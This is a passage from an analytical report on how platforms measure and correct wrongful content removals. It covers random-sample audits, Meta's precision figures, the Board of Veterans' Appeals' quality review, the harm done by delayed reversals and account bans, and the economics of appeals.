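Reviewers then compare each post with the rules in force at the time. They should not know what the platform decided or whether the user appealed. A reviewer who knows that the platform removed every post in the sample may lean towards agreeing with the removals, so the platform can mix in posts that it left up.

Reviewers' mistakes inflate the measured error rate when most removals are right. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sampled removals are wrongful and that a reviewer misjudges 5% of posts in each direction. The reviewer recognises 95 of the wrongful removals but also marks 45 of the 900 rightful ones as wrongful, so the measured rate is 14% instead of 10%. Adding a second reviewer, and a third to settle disagreements, lowers it to 10.6% if the three make unrelated mistakes. Meta's *Precision* (2025), a page on the company's method, describes this arrangement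 as one that Meta "may" use.

A platform often samples some categories more heavily than others and has to correct for this when it estimates its overall error rate. Suppose a platform removed 900,000 posts for spam and 100,000 for hate speech, and reviewers judge 1,000 of each. They find 20 wrongful removals among the spam and 200 among the hate speech. That is 220 errors in 2,000 posts, or 11%, but spam makes up nine tenths of the removals and only half of the sample. Applying each rate to its own category gives 18,000 wrongful spam removals and 20,000 wrongful hate speech removals, so the corrected estimate is 38,000 in a million, or 3.8%.

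Chance affects which posts the computer picks, so the estimate needs a range around it, here 3.0% to 4.6%. This is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that if the platform repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true error rate.

Even a small audit can show that Platforms A and B, whose appeal figures were identical, have different error rates. If careful reviewers checked 1,000 random removals from each, they would find about 20 wrongful ones at A and 200 at B. Allowing for chance, they would estimate A's error rate at about 1% to 3% and B's at about 17% to 23%.

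### How many posts reviewers have to judge

The margin of error depends on the precision p and the number of posts n in the sample:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

With a precision of 90% and a margin of error of one percentage point, the required sample size is 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96/0.01)², or 3,458. Wei and colleagues give the same number in their audit cost calculations. The number of removals hardly matters, so a sample of this size is about as good for a platform with 300 million removals as for one with a million.

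A platform that makes fewer mistakes needs a larger sample to measure them well. If 1% of removals are wrongful, a sample of 381 posts gives a margin of error of one point, so the estimate could be anywhere from zero to 2%. Narrowing that range to between 0.9% and 1.1% takes about 38,000 posts. A random sample of 200 removals would include no wrongful ones about 13% of the time, and the standard formula would then give an error rate of zero with a margin of zero. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* warns that standard intervals tend to be too narrow when precision is near 99%.

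The person who labelled comments for Wei and colleagues checked about 600 an hour for personal attacks. At that rate, 3,458 comments would take less than six hours. Even at two minutes each, they would take one person about three working weeks, so the cost of labelling is a weak reason for a large platform not to publish its precision.

Judging the posts is harder than doing the statistics. Wei and colleagues expect many of the wrongful removals to be borderline cases, because those are the cases software gets wrong. If the audit concerns illegal content, the platform may need a trained lawyer, and some cases may have to wait for a court. Platforms also keep refining their rules, so reviewers need a lot of training.

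A platform can also use random samples to estimate how many rule-breaking posts it left up, which it can't learn from appeals against removals. This takes far more work because such posts are rare. On the hypothetical platform where users publish a million posts a month, 3,000 of the 990,000 posts that stayed up broke a rule, or 0.3%. To estimate that share to within a tenth of its value, reviewers would have to judge about 128,000 posts.

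Wei and colleagues found a way to reduce the number of posts people need to review. A classifier scores the posts that stayed up, the platform groups them by score, and reviewers judge more posts from the groups where the answer varies most. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still judge every sampled post and each group is weighted by its size. They tested it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, after a simple keyword filter had caught only 33% of the toxic ones. Estimating the share of toxic comments left up, to within a fifth of its value, took 2,247 judgments with a plain random sample and about 940 with the grouped one.

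The researchers then applied the method to six Reddit communities. In r/politics, about 7% of visible comments were personal attacks, and moderators had removed at most a tenth of all attacks. In r/legaladvice, 1.5% of visible comments were attacks, and moderators had removed up to 84% of all attacks. The true removal rates are probably lower, because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was a personal attack. A low reversal rate in r/politics would not show that most of the attacks had stayed up.

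### What Meta's samples show

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for July to September 2025, based on samples of decisions by both software and people. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports an estimated total of more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day across the two platforms.

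Meta calculates such totals category by category, as in the spam and hate speech example. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter, but on fewer than ten million for violence and incitement. Applying the precision of spam removals to the violence category would give the wrong total. Meta therefore measures each category's precision separately, multiplies it by the number of removals in that category and adds up the results.

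Meta also reported its mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content produced on the two platforms, most of which nobody would consider removing.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives average precision by the end of June 2026 as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. On Instagram, the share of wrongful removals had fallen from as much as 13% to about 8%, a large improvement if Meta measured it the same way both times. The change on Facebook could be chance, since with 3,458 posts in each sample, two estimates would have to differ by about 1.4 points to make chance an unlikely explanation. Meta's summaries give only rounded averages, without sample sizes or confidence intervals.

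A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta didn't say how long the increase lasted. If wrongful removals had doubled from 570,000 a day for three days, 1.7 million more posts would have been removed by mistake, but the quarterly total would have risen by only about 3%. In a sample of 3,458 removals, reviewers would find about 11 more errors than the usual 346, a difference well within chance variation.

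Appeals may reveal a bug like this sooner. Users start complaining within hours, and a platform that counts successful appeals every day could see the number jump while the bug is still active. A random sample would have to be very large, or drawn daily, to reveal the bug as quickly.

### Setting the samples beside the appeals

After user appeals, Facebook restored 3.3% of the ordinary posts it removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. If about 10% of those removals were wrongful, appeals recovered roughly a third of the wrongly removed posts. The share is probably lower, since not every restored post had been wrongly removed.

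The 3.3% covers the EU from January to June 2025, while the 10% covers the whole world from July to September. The share of errors that appeals recovered depends heavily on the EU's error rate in the earlier period, which Meta hasn't published.

| Wrongful share of Facebook's EU removals, January to June 2025 | Recovered through appeals, at most |
|---|---|
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 15% | 22% |

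Meta's mistakes seem to have fallen during 2025. It began loosening its rules and reducing automatic enforcement in January, and by the middle of the year it reported 75% fewer enforcement mistakes a week in the US. If the EU followed the same trend, Meta's error rate there was higher in the first half of the year than in the third quarter, and appeals corrected less than a third of the mistakes. But the January changes were aimed partly at the US, and EU users may have faced a different mix of removals.

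Outside the EU, appeals probably recover a smaller share, because many users have no legal right to one. If Facebook restored 3.3% of its removals worldwide, it would have put back about 12 million of the 36.5 million posts it wrongly removed in the third quarter and left more than 24 million down.

Meta's figures for EU regulators are a closer match in time to the random samples. For July to December 2025, Meta reported a precision of 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram, which means that 4% and 3% of decisions were mistakes. The worldwide samples from the first half of that period imply higher rates, about 10% on Facebook and up to 13% on Instagram. Some of the gap may arise because Meta's software works better in Europe or because the EU figures cover only automated decisions. But if Meta calculated the EU figures from its restorations, which seems possible, most of the gap consists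 of mistakes that nobody appealed or that the second review upheld.

### What a sample can miss

An audit measures whether removals followed the rules as the auditors understand them. Auditors who learned the rules from the same training material as the platform's moderators will repeat any misreading in it, just as a second review does. Having three of them label each post doesn't fix this. An audit also can't show that a rule itself is bad, as with Meta's former ban on the word "shaheed".

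Changes in the auditors' training can change the results even if the platform's decisions stay the same. Meta also uses samples to estimate the prevalence of harmful content, roughly the share of what people see that breaks the rules. On Instagram, the estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. If the precision samples go through the same process, reviewers who learn to recognise more violations will also judge more removals correct, and precision will rise without any improvement in the software.

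In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, but it made no such announcement about precision. If it also used AI to measure precision, similar models might remove a post and then judge whether the removal was right. Wei and colleagues warn that relying only on classifiers for the correct answer biases the estimate, because classifiers make mistakes too. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* points out that if engineers tune the software on the same posts that auditors use, the audit will show a higher precision than the software achieves on new material.

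Small languages hardly appear in a worldwide sample. A language that accounts for one removal in a thousand would supply three or four posts in a sample of 3,458. Meta says it samples multiple languages and is confident that the worldwide estimate is representative. That may be true, but it doesn't provide an estimate for Maltese users. A separate sample of 3,458 posts for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 83,000 judgments. At two minutes each, that is less than half an hour for every member of Meta's EU moderation staff if they shared the work equally, though few of them will know Maltese.

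Rare categories have the same problem. Where Meta has too few samples to calculate a category's precision, it uses the figure for the next broader group. Borrowing an estimate from milder categories is least satisfactory for accusations as serious as child exploitation. Suppose a platform makes 400,000 removals under a rule on child exploitation, and only 70% are correct. If it applies a broader group's precision of 90%, it will estimate 40,000 wrongful removals instead of 120,000.

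Meta's measure covers "the majority" of its enforcement actions under its rules, but the share it leaves out is unknown. Meta defines the measure in terms of content, which suggests that it excludes account closures. That would be a large omission, because Facebook closed more than four times as many accounts as it removed ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025.

Each removal also counts once in a random sample, however many people it affects. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during its national day of action. The organisers said the account was down for about 90 minutes at the height of the events (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). A random sample of account suspensions would almost certainly miss this one, and if it were included, it would count the same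 as the suspension of a spammer with no followers.

Finally, Meta draws the samples, trains the reviewers and chooses what to publish, and nobody outside the company can repeat the audit. Its precision figures aren't flattering, which makes them more believable than the 96% and 97% on the EU form. But Meta had already admitted in late 2024 that its error rates were too high, and a modest first figure makes it easier to show improvement later.

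### When a US agency audited its own decisions

An organisation can check a proper random sample of its work and still misjudge its quality, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did. The Board, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, decides veterans' appeals over benefits, mostly for disability. Veterans who lose there can appeal to a federal court. In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme in which experienced staff lawyers checked a random 5% of draft decisions and wrote to the judge about any errors, which the judge could correct before the decision went out. For more than a decade the Board told Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019).

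*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used the random selection of drafts for lawyers to check as a natural experiment. Because the selection was random, the checked and unchecked cases should have been alike otherwise. If the checks removed errors that mattered, veterans should have appealed fewer of the checked decisions, and the court should have overturned fewer of them. Across nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016, the checks had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

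The main reason seems to be that the lawyers and the court counted different things as errors. When a veteran appealed a decision in which the lawyers had found no error, the court sent the case back to the Board nearly three quarters of the time.

A high accuracy rate can coexist with a high rate of returned cases. If veterans appealed 7.5% of decisions and the court sent back 80% of those, it would return 6% of all decisions, which is compatible with an accuracy of 94%. But in that case the lawyers should have found most of the errors that the court later found, and the court should rarely have sent back a decision they had passed. The court sent back most of the appealed decisions they had passed, so the 94% can't have meant that 94% of decisions would satisfy the court.

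The Board's sampling was sound, but its reviews counted only a narrow kind of error. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the Board checked about 300 decisions a month. It drew separate samples for its old and new appeal procedures and calculated a margin of about five points for a month and 1.5 points for a year. These margins follow from the same formula as the 3,458 posts. But the lawyers counted only errors that they considered "undebatable", and most of the team and its chief had to agree on each one. A smaller margin would have made the estimate of these errors more exact, but it would not have included any other errors.

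The court's figure isn't the true error rate either. Over three fiscal years it sent back about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not explained its findings well enough. A badly explained refusal may still be right. Lawyers for the veteran and the department can also agree to return a case before a judge rules. Veterans who go to court are a selected group, like the users who take a dispute with a platform to an outside body.

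In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, who had run the quality review office at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used its quality review programme to reassure Congress with an appearance of accuracy. The Government Accountability Office later found that the Board had no written procedure for calculating its accuracy rate and had lost data, so nobody could verify the rates for two of the four years it examined. If a platform publishes a precision of 91% without the sample size, labelling instructions or raw counts, the public has to take that figure on trust too.

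The Board's random reviews still found errors that appeals could not, because they included decisions nobody had appealed. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for a US agency that advises on administrative procedure, note that errors were about as common among these decisions as among all decisions. The two rates would be close anyway if veterans appealed only a small share, so this doesn't prove that they chose their appeals badly, but it does show that many faulty decisions went unchallenged. The report gives several reasons why people in other systems don't appeal, including the cost and the lack of a lawyer. Detention also affects whether immigrants appeal, however flawed the order.

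The same report recommends combining a random sample with extra checks where an agency suspects errors. The appeals council of the US Social Security Administration does this for decisions on benefits. Choosing auditors is still difficult, because agency staff know the work but have a stake in the result, while outsiders are more independent but less expert. A platform faces the same choice when it decides whether its own moderators or an outside firm should label the sample.

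Tracking the same cases through both audit and appeal would show whether auditors and appeal reviewers apply the same standard. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, the US Department of Labor's Denied Claims Accuracy programme, which audits refusals of unemployment benefits, has kept such linked records since 2001. The paper says the overlap at most platforms is too small for detailed comparisons. But if Facebook audited 3,458 random removals and later restored 3.3% of them on appeal, it would have about 114 cases to compare. If the auditors had marked most of those 114 removals as correct, they would be more lenient towards Facebook than its own appeal reviewers, and the published precision would be too high.

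## What does a wrongful removal cost when it is later reversed?

In counts of removals and reversals, a deleted two-line comment and a closed account are each one case, but their effects on users are hardly comparable. A reversal restores the post or account but not the time lost in between, which matters far more to some users than to others.

### Lost audience

Suppose attention to a post halves every 24 hours, and the platform removes it at once and restores it after 48 hours. Half of its audience would have seen it on the first day and a quarter on the second, so it has lost 75%. More generally, if attention halves every h hours and the post stays hidden for its first t hours, the share of its audience that it loses is

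1 − 2^(−t/h)

The formula assumes that a restored post gets as much attention as any other post of its age. A platform could avoid much of the loss by showing restored posts as if they were new, except when a post is about something that has already ended.

The measured half-lives of posts are well below 24 hours. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) estimated a median of about 80 minutes by repeatedly checking how often Twitter had shown each tweet. After a day, about 95% of tweets got practically no more views. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) followed about two million Facebook posts by US news publishers in the weeks around New Year 2021 and found that 90% of all comments, shares and reactions came within 30 hours. If engagement falls exponentially, the half-life is about nine hours (30 divided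 by the base-2 logarithm of 10). Posts by private individuals may lose attention at a different rate.

| Half-life | Hidden for 54 minutes | Hidden for 9 hours | Hidden for 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (assumed) | 3% | 23% | 75% |
| 9 hours (Facebook news posts) | 7% | 50% | 98% |
| 80 minutes (tweets) | 37% | 99% | almost 100% |

A wrongly removed post starts losing its audience before the user complains. Meta's median time for deciding a complaint in the EU was 0.9 hours in the first half of 2025, but someone who sleeps through the removal and appeals in the morning can easily lose nine hours. X, formerly Twitter, had not decided 71% of the appeals it reported for the second half of 2025. An out-of-court dispute body normally has 90 days to decide, so a user who wins there can get the post back long after its audience has lost interest.

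A post loses less of its audience when it is removed late. Half of the removed posts that Goldstein and colleagues found had been up for at least 21 hours, and they estimate that the removals prevented only 21% of the expected reactions, close to the 20% the formula gives. They couldn't tell Facebook's removals from posts that publishers had deleted themselves, though they think most were Facebook's. A post wrongly removed at that age would lose about a fifth of its audience, even if nobody reversed the removal. The history teacher's photograph, which software took down within seconds, would lose almost all of its audience unless she got it back quickly.

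The losses are also unequal. Of the 3,843 posts removed in the ordinary weeks of the study, 61 had gone viral, and these missed an average of 7,289 further reactions each, compared with 151 for the others. Timing matters too. Instagram suspended the No Kings account for 90 minutes. With a nine-hour half-life, a new post would lose only 11% of its audience in that time, but the organisers lost those minutes at the height of their day of protest.

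### Income, archives and linked accounts

On 24 September 2026 Meta closed the Facebook account that Jasmine Ault of Toronto had kept for 20 years, along with an Instagram account from 2011 and another for her dog. Five days later she had still reached only chatbots, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). She couldn't look at her old photographs and posts, or tell her friends that she hadn't blocked them. Ault works in marketing and had used the accounts to attract consulting clients, who could no longer see her work. She suspects somebody tried to hack her account. Meta hasn't said publicly which rule it thinks she broke, so outsiders can't tell whether the closure was wrongful.

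The damage can spread from one service to another. A Google account may hold a person's email, photographs and files, and receive the password resets for their other accounts. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Ed Andersen, a developer, said Google froze his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. Although he kept his Google account, the freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended his channel from the programme through which YouTube pays creators.

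Restrictions short of removal can also cost creators money. Most of YouTube's reversals in early 2025 lifted limits on earning from a video. If a video's daily views halve every 24 hours and YouTube lifts the limit after 48 hours, the video has already had three quarters of its views, and the creator earns less from them unless YouTube pays the difference afterwards.

Reversing a ban may not restore everything in a user's archive. Google can delete an account that has been disabled for a year, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026). The company says it doesn't delete data straight after a ban. Some users on X nevertheless reported missing files and emails when they regained their accounts, though nobody has checked these individual complaints.

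### Strikes, accusations and the work of appealing

Meta's strikes expire after a year, so a wrongful strike that the user doesn't contest counts towards further penalties until then. Users can't easily work out how close they are to the next penalty because Meta's pages are inconsistent. The Oversight Board found that one page lists a 30-day restriction after five strikes and another after ten. On Instagram, the only temporary penalty is a ban on live broadcasting, a feature available only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. Users with fewer followers might hardly notice their strikes until they lose the account.

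A wrongful account closure can also lead to a second one. Meta forbids people it has banned from opening new accounts, and some users told the Board that they had lost a replacement account for this reason. An auditor who looked only at the second closure would count it as correct, even if the first was wrongful.

Accusations of child sexual exploitation are the most damaging, and Meta can close an account over a single violation. Many of the people who wrote to the Board said they had faced this accusation without ever posting anything related to it. SmarterArticles recounts that in June 2025 Meta closed the Instagram account an Australian beautician had built up for her business over nine years, after she posted a video of herself with her daughter. She appealed within minutes, but Meta rejected the appeal. It restored the account only after ABC News asked about it, and it apologized to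 her but not to others who had heard about the accusation.

Such mistakes may become harder to undo as companies share more information. The Board wants them to warn one another about accounts that credibly threaten violence, as some already do about child safety through a programme called Lantern. This would help people whom an abuser follows from site to site. But if one company makes a mistake and another acts on it, a reversal at the first won't help the user at the second unless the first company shares the correction too.

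Appealing also takes time and sometimes money. Ault told CBC News that she spent about 26 hours trying to appeal, according to SmarterArticles. She also paid US$14.99 for Meta's premium subscription in the hope of reaching a person, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket because she had used up her "support interactions". Most appeals take far less effort, but users file many of them. If each of the roughly 7.1 million appeals that TikTok decided in the user's favour in the second half of 2025 took five minutes to write, users spent about 590,000 hours on them.

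### Do people post less afterwards?

Some users may post less after a removal because they fear another one. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, looked for this in 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They used the public comments in which moderators explain a removal, and compared how often each user posted before and after. They gave each user a withdrawal score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for sharper drops in posting.

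The average withdrawal score was 0.145 after removals for harmful or illegal content and 0.081 after removals for formatting mistakes. The researchers' formula gives 0.065 to a user whose posting didn't change, so these averages indicate less withdrawal than they seem to. Withdrawal was weakest when a bot had removed the post and strongest when the notice came from an account representing the whole moderator team. The researchers suggest that people take a decision by software less personally. More than half of the bots' removals were for easily fixed problems, such as an account being too new, but the difference also appeared within each type of rule.

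The study can't show that removals caused the withdrawal. People often post in bursts, and someone who loses a post during a burst would probably have slowed down anyway. An earlier study, *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), examined how users behaved after moderators of ChangeMyView, a debating community on Reddit, removed 22,788 comments by hand. A simple before-and-after comparison suggested several changes, but a stricter analysis attributed only one to the removals, an improvement among users who stayed.

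Neither study separates wrongful removals from rightful ones. It would be a loss if the history teacher stopped posting, but a removal has partly worked if it silences somebody who posted threats. Rumours of penalties can also make people cautious. One participant in *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025), a study of the accessibility of reporting tools on Facebook and X, was afraid to try the tools because she had heard that users could end up in "Facebook prison".

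### Who gets an account back

On 28 November 2026 the programmer Noah Dunnagan posted on X that Google had disabled his account. Millions of people saw the post, an employee of Google DeepMind publicly promised that the company would fix the problem, and Dunnagan had the account back within a day. Google called the suspension a mistake by the systems that look for hijacked accounts and said it would let more users recover accounts by text message. The suspension did Dunnagan little harm because it was a secondary account. Google restored it quickly because he had an audience and the attention of someone inside the company, and Ault had neither when she tried to appeal.

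Publicity seems to have helped others too. The Canadian Press reports that Meta restored some of the accounts that The New York Times had asked about in July. But journalists mostly hear from people the ordinary process has failed, so these cases can't show how often publicity is necessary. Facebook restored 861,537 accounts in the EU after appeals in the first half of 2025, and reporters could have been involved in only a tiny fraction of them.

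On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent account closure. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had shown a journalist's face behind a bullseye, and she wanted the account closed. Meta reviewed the threats properly only after she complained to employees she knew. The Board pointed out that a user without such connections would have had no recourse.

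The Board found that Meta was right to close the account but said this did not endorse how the company closes accounts in general. The public comments it received came largely from people who didn't understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many had lost friends, customers or followers, and some could not download what they had posted. One commenter on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) described losing an Instagram account more than 15 years old, along with a Threads account, after copyright complaints.

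In response, the Board set out principles for account closures. Users should be told which rule they broke and whether software made the decision, and they should be able to give written reasons when they appeal. The Board considers an appeal ineffective if it puts the same information through the same automated process, and it wants people to review the doubtful cases first. It also wants penalties between a ban on live broadcasting and permanent closure, such as a period in which the user can read but not post. Under that penalty, a wrongly punished user would be unable to post for days or weeks instead of losing the account.

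Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, but it expects to make them in later account cases. Under its current rules, users who lose an account can't bring their own case to the Board. Meta told MediaPost that it welcomed the decision and would review the Board's proposals (*Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*).

### Who bears the costs

There is little evidence on which groups lose most. The differences between languages in Facebook's restoration figures may partly reflect who appeals. Researchers who ask users directly face a different problem. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) collected 588 responses within two weeks by inviting Arab users to submit posts that Facebook had removed during the 2021 conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The responses are useful for examining what Facebook removed, but they can't show whether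 Arabic speakers lost more posts than others, because the invitation went to people who had lost posts and spread through social networks during a campaign against the app.

*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) surveyed marginalised users and a comparison group of other users about how often TikTok removed or suppressed different kinds of content. Users can usually tell when a video has been removed. But the survey's example of suppression was a video with very few views, which can have many causes, so the answers about suppression reflect what users suspected. The answers about removals are more reliable, but they don't show whether the removals were wrongful.

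A concrete loss is easier to identify when someone depends on a platform for a living. A shopkeeper whose account is closed loses posts, as a private user would, but also loses the means of finding customers. Small business owners may be in the worst position, because they can't simply start again elsewhere, as casual users can, and don't have millions of readers to complain to, as Dunnagan does.

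### Compensation

Users who win an appeal normally get back the post or the account. In the EU, Article 54 of the DSA also lets them seek compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of the act. A mistaken removal isn't automatically a breach, so a user would have to show, for example, that the platform gave no reasons or left the appeal entirely to software. They would then have to prove the loss under national law, which is difficult when the loss consists of readers who never saw the post.

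If a user wins before an out-of-court dispute body, Article 21 requires the platform to reimburse reasonable expenses connected with the dispute. That might cover the cost of preparing the case but not lost clients. Neither provision helps Ault, who is in Canada. After admitting their mistakes, Meta apologised to the Australian beautician and Google promised Dunnagan and other users a better recovery process.

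### Small losses, and harm from posts that stay up

Many wrongful removals do little harm. If Facebook restores a comment within an hour, its writer may never notice it was gone, and briefly demoting an old photograph affects almost nobody. Many closed accounts also belonged to people who had broken the rules. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined Twitter users in eight language groups and found that those who posted more hateful, adult or scam content were more likely to be suspended. Among suspended users whose sampled tweet was neutral, only a small fraction of the suspensions were clearly unrelated to what the user had posted.

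Posts that platforms wrongly leave up can also silence people, and some of the harm they do is worse than anything a removal does. The journalist in the Oversight Board's case said that the threats had forced her to take security measures that restricted her work and private life. The Board cites research on women journalists who had been attacked online, which found that 30% had censored themselves and 20% had withdrawn from all online interaction.

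Speed matters both when a platform wrongly removes a post and when it wrongly leaves one up. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, measured how long content that five platforms had classed as illegal stayed up in 2024. The typical delay ranged from days to weeks. In their simulation of a network of about 10,000 accounts, removal within hours greatly reduced how many people saw illegal content, while removal after more than a couple of weeks made almost no difference. They also warn that faster decisions may be less accurate.

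Assuming the nine-hour half-life, a platform that removes a threat one hour after it appears prevents 93% of the threat's audience from seeing it. A harmless post removed just as quickly loses about 6% of its audience if the platform restores it 54 minutes later, and about 90% if restoring it takes 48 hours.

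## Do reversals lead platforms to fix the cause?

A reversal corrects one decision, but the platform can also use it to find out what went wrong and avoid repeating the mistake with other users. Preventing repeat mistakes matters more for the quality of the system, because most wronged users never appeal.

### Why appeals are a cheap way to find mistakes

The strongest argument for appeals comes from the economics of courts. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argues that people who lose a case often know whether the court got it wrong, and that a right of appeal uses this knowledge. The higher court hears only the cases they appeal, so it corrects many errors with little work. Shavell concluded that spending on appeals may be better value than spending on more careful first decisions. The argument also explains why the losers, rather than the higher court,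 choose which cases get a second hearing.

Platform A's reviewers found 12,000 mistakes in 40,000 appeals, or one for every 3.3 appeals they read. Only 2% of the platform's removals were wrongful, so if they had reread removals at random, they would have needed to read about 50 to find one mistake. On Platform B, where a fifth of removals were wrongful, they would have needed to read about five. Appeals therefore save reviewers the most work when few of the first decisions are wrong.

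Appeals also give successful users a remedy, which a statistical check alone doesn't, and they give the platform labelled mistakes it can use to retrain its software. But the platform can't safely assume that the removals nobody appealed were correct. If Platform B did, it would retrain its classifier on 188,000 mistakes labelled as correct decisions.

The argument works only under certain conditions. Suppose a post is worth v to its owner, and c is the value of the time and trouble an appeal takes. As before, s is the chance that the second review reverses a wrongful removal, and f the chance that it reverses a rightful one. A wronged user gains from appealing if s·v is more than c, and a rule-breaker gains if f·v is more than c. If the post is worth €10 to each, s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the appeal is worth €9 to the wronged user and €1 to the rule-breaker. Only the wronged user then gains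 from appealing if c is between €1 and €9.

This separation fails if users don't understand the rule, because they can't tell which group they belong to. It also fails if appealing costs too much. Even a wronged user won't appeal the removal of a comment worth 50 cents once the cost passes 45 cents. And it fails if the reviewer can't tell the cases apart, because s and f are then equal and no cost separates the two groups.

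Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, objected that Shavell took the quality of the first decision as fixed and so overrated appeals. A platform, for example, could spend its appeals budget on a better classifier. Moderators might also take less care if they expect an appeal to catch their mistakes.

Schwartz also objected that the judges in Shavell's model infer nothing from the fact that somebody appealed. If only wronged people appeal, a judge who knows this can reverse every case without reading it, and then everybody has a reason to appeal. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, was not persuaded. His model assumes that judges look only at what happened at the trial. That seems a fair description of a moderator working through a queue with a rulebook, but it may be less true of software that has learned from past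 appeals.

### Why critics want statistical checks

In the 1970s the Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that individual appeals are a poor way to control the quality of decisions in agencies that handle large numbers of cases, and that these agencies need statistical quality control. His main example was US disability benefits, a programme that processed 1.3 million cases in 1978. An appeal settles one person's claim, but the agency doesn't learn from it how often its staff are wrong, and the employee who made the mistake may never hear about it.

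*How Much of What Quality* (Mashaw, 1980) described how little the agency's quality control could achieve. Reviewers at the office that heard appeals noted only fairly clear errors. They looked at cases after the decisions had taken effect, too late to correct wrongly granted benefits, and they didn't report errors directly to the judges who made them. The office knew that this limited what judges could learn. Federal courts reversed or sent back nearly half of the benefit refusals appealed to them.

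Mashaw also asked how much accuracy is worth. An average disability claim was worth about $30,000 and cost less than $500 to decide, so getting one more case in every hundred right would be worth $300 per claim and would justify a 60% larger budget. He thought this calculation too simple, because some errors do more harm than others. Refusing a severely disabled person does great harm, while a borderline case could reasonably go either way, and borderline errors are also the hardest to detect. He therefore saw some sense in concentrating on clear errors.

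The same reasoning suggests that a platform should worry less about borderline insults than about plainly harmless posts and closed accounts, though the sums differ. If a comment is worth ten cents to its writer, one more correct decision in every hundred is worth a tenth of a cent per comment. That would hardly pay for reviewing each comment more carefully, but it could easily pay for repairing a fault that affects a million comments.

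*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, argues that platforms make their most important decisions before any appeal, such as where to set a classifier's threshold or how many reviewers to hire. Lowering that threshold slightly can remove more posts in an afternoon than appeals restore in a month.

One good objection to this view is that a better threshold next month doesn't restore the history teacher's photograph. Another is that statistical control can fail, as the random checks at the Board of Veterans' Appeals did. Ames and Handan-Nader, who studied that programme with colleagues, conclude that neither courts nor an agency's own managers can ensure accuracy alone. They recommend combining court intervention, oversight by the people affected and internal management.

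In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argued that automation makes some traditional protections ineffective, and that quality control in which officials look for faults themselves can partly replace them. Someone who contests a software decision usually can't see the code or the stored image behind it. But their complaint may still be the first sign of a fault, so a platform has reason to use appeals in its quality control.

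### From a reversal to a repair

Suppose the teacher's poster is in the platform's database of banned images, and the software removes 5,000 copies of it. Two hundred users appeal and 180 win. Each reviewer sees one harmless photograph, restores it and moves on, and nobody notices these 180 cases among 12,000 reversals.

To notice them, the platform has to record what caused each removal, such as a stored image, a classifier version, a rule or an instruction to reviewers. If it then groups the appeals by stored image, the image of the poster stands out, because 90% of appeals against removals it caused succeed, compared with 30% of appeals overall.

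The platform doesn't have to wait for 200 appeals. If 30% of appeals normally succeed, the chance that at least nine out of ten succeed for an ordinary image is about 1 in 7,000. An alarm triggered at nine out of ten would sometimes be false, but checking one image takes a few minutes. A sudden fault, such as Meta's bug in late 2025, may show up as a jump from one day to the next. An image that has been in the store for years causes no jump, so the platform has to compare its appeal success rate with that of other images.

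Someone then has to fix the cause. The platform can remove a wrong image from the store in seconds, but a poor classifier needs a new threshold or more training, and a bad rule needs rewriting. The platform also has to go back to the 4,820 copies that are still down, most of which nobody appealed, and cancel any strikes that came with them. In this case it has to check the captions before restoring copies, because some were posted by people praising the extremist movement.

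Finally, the platform should check a random sample of the next month's removals to see whether the mistake has stopped, and a sample of posts left up to see whether it is now missing propaganda. A fall in appeals wouldn't be enough to show that the repair worked, since users might have given up on appealing.

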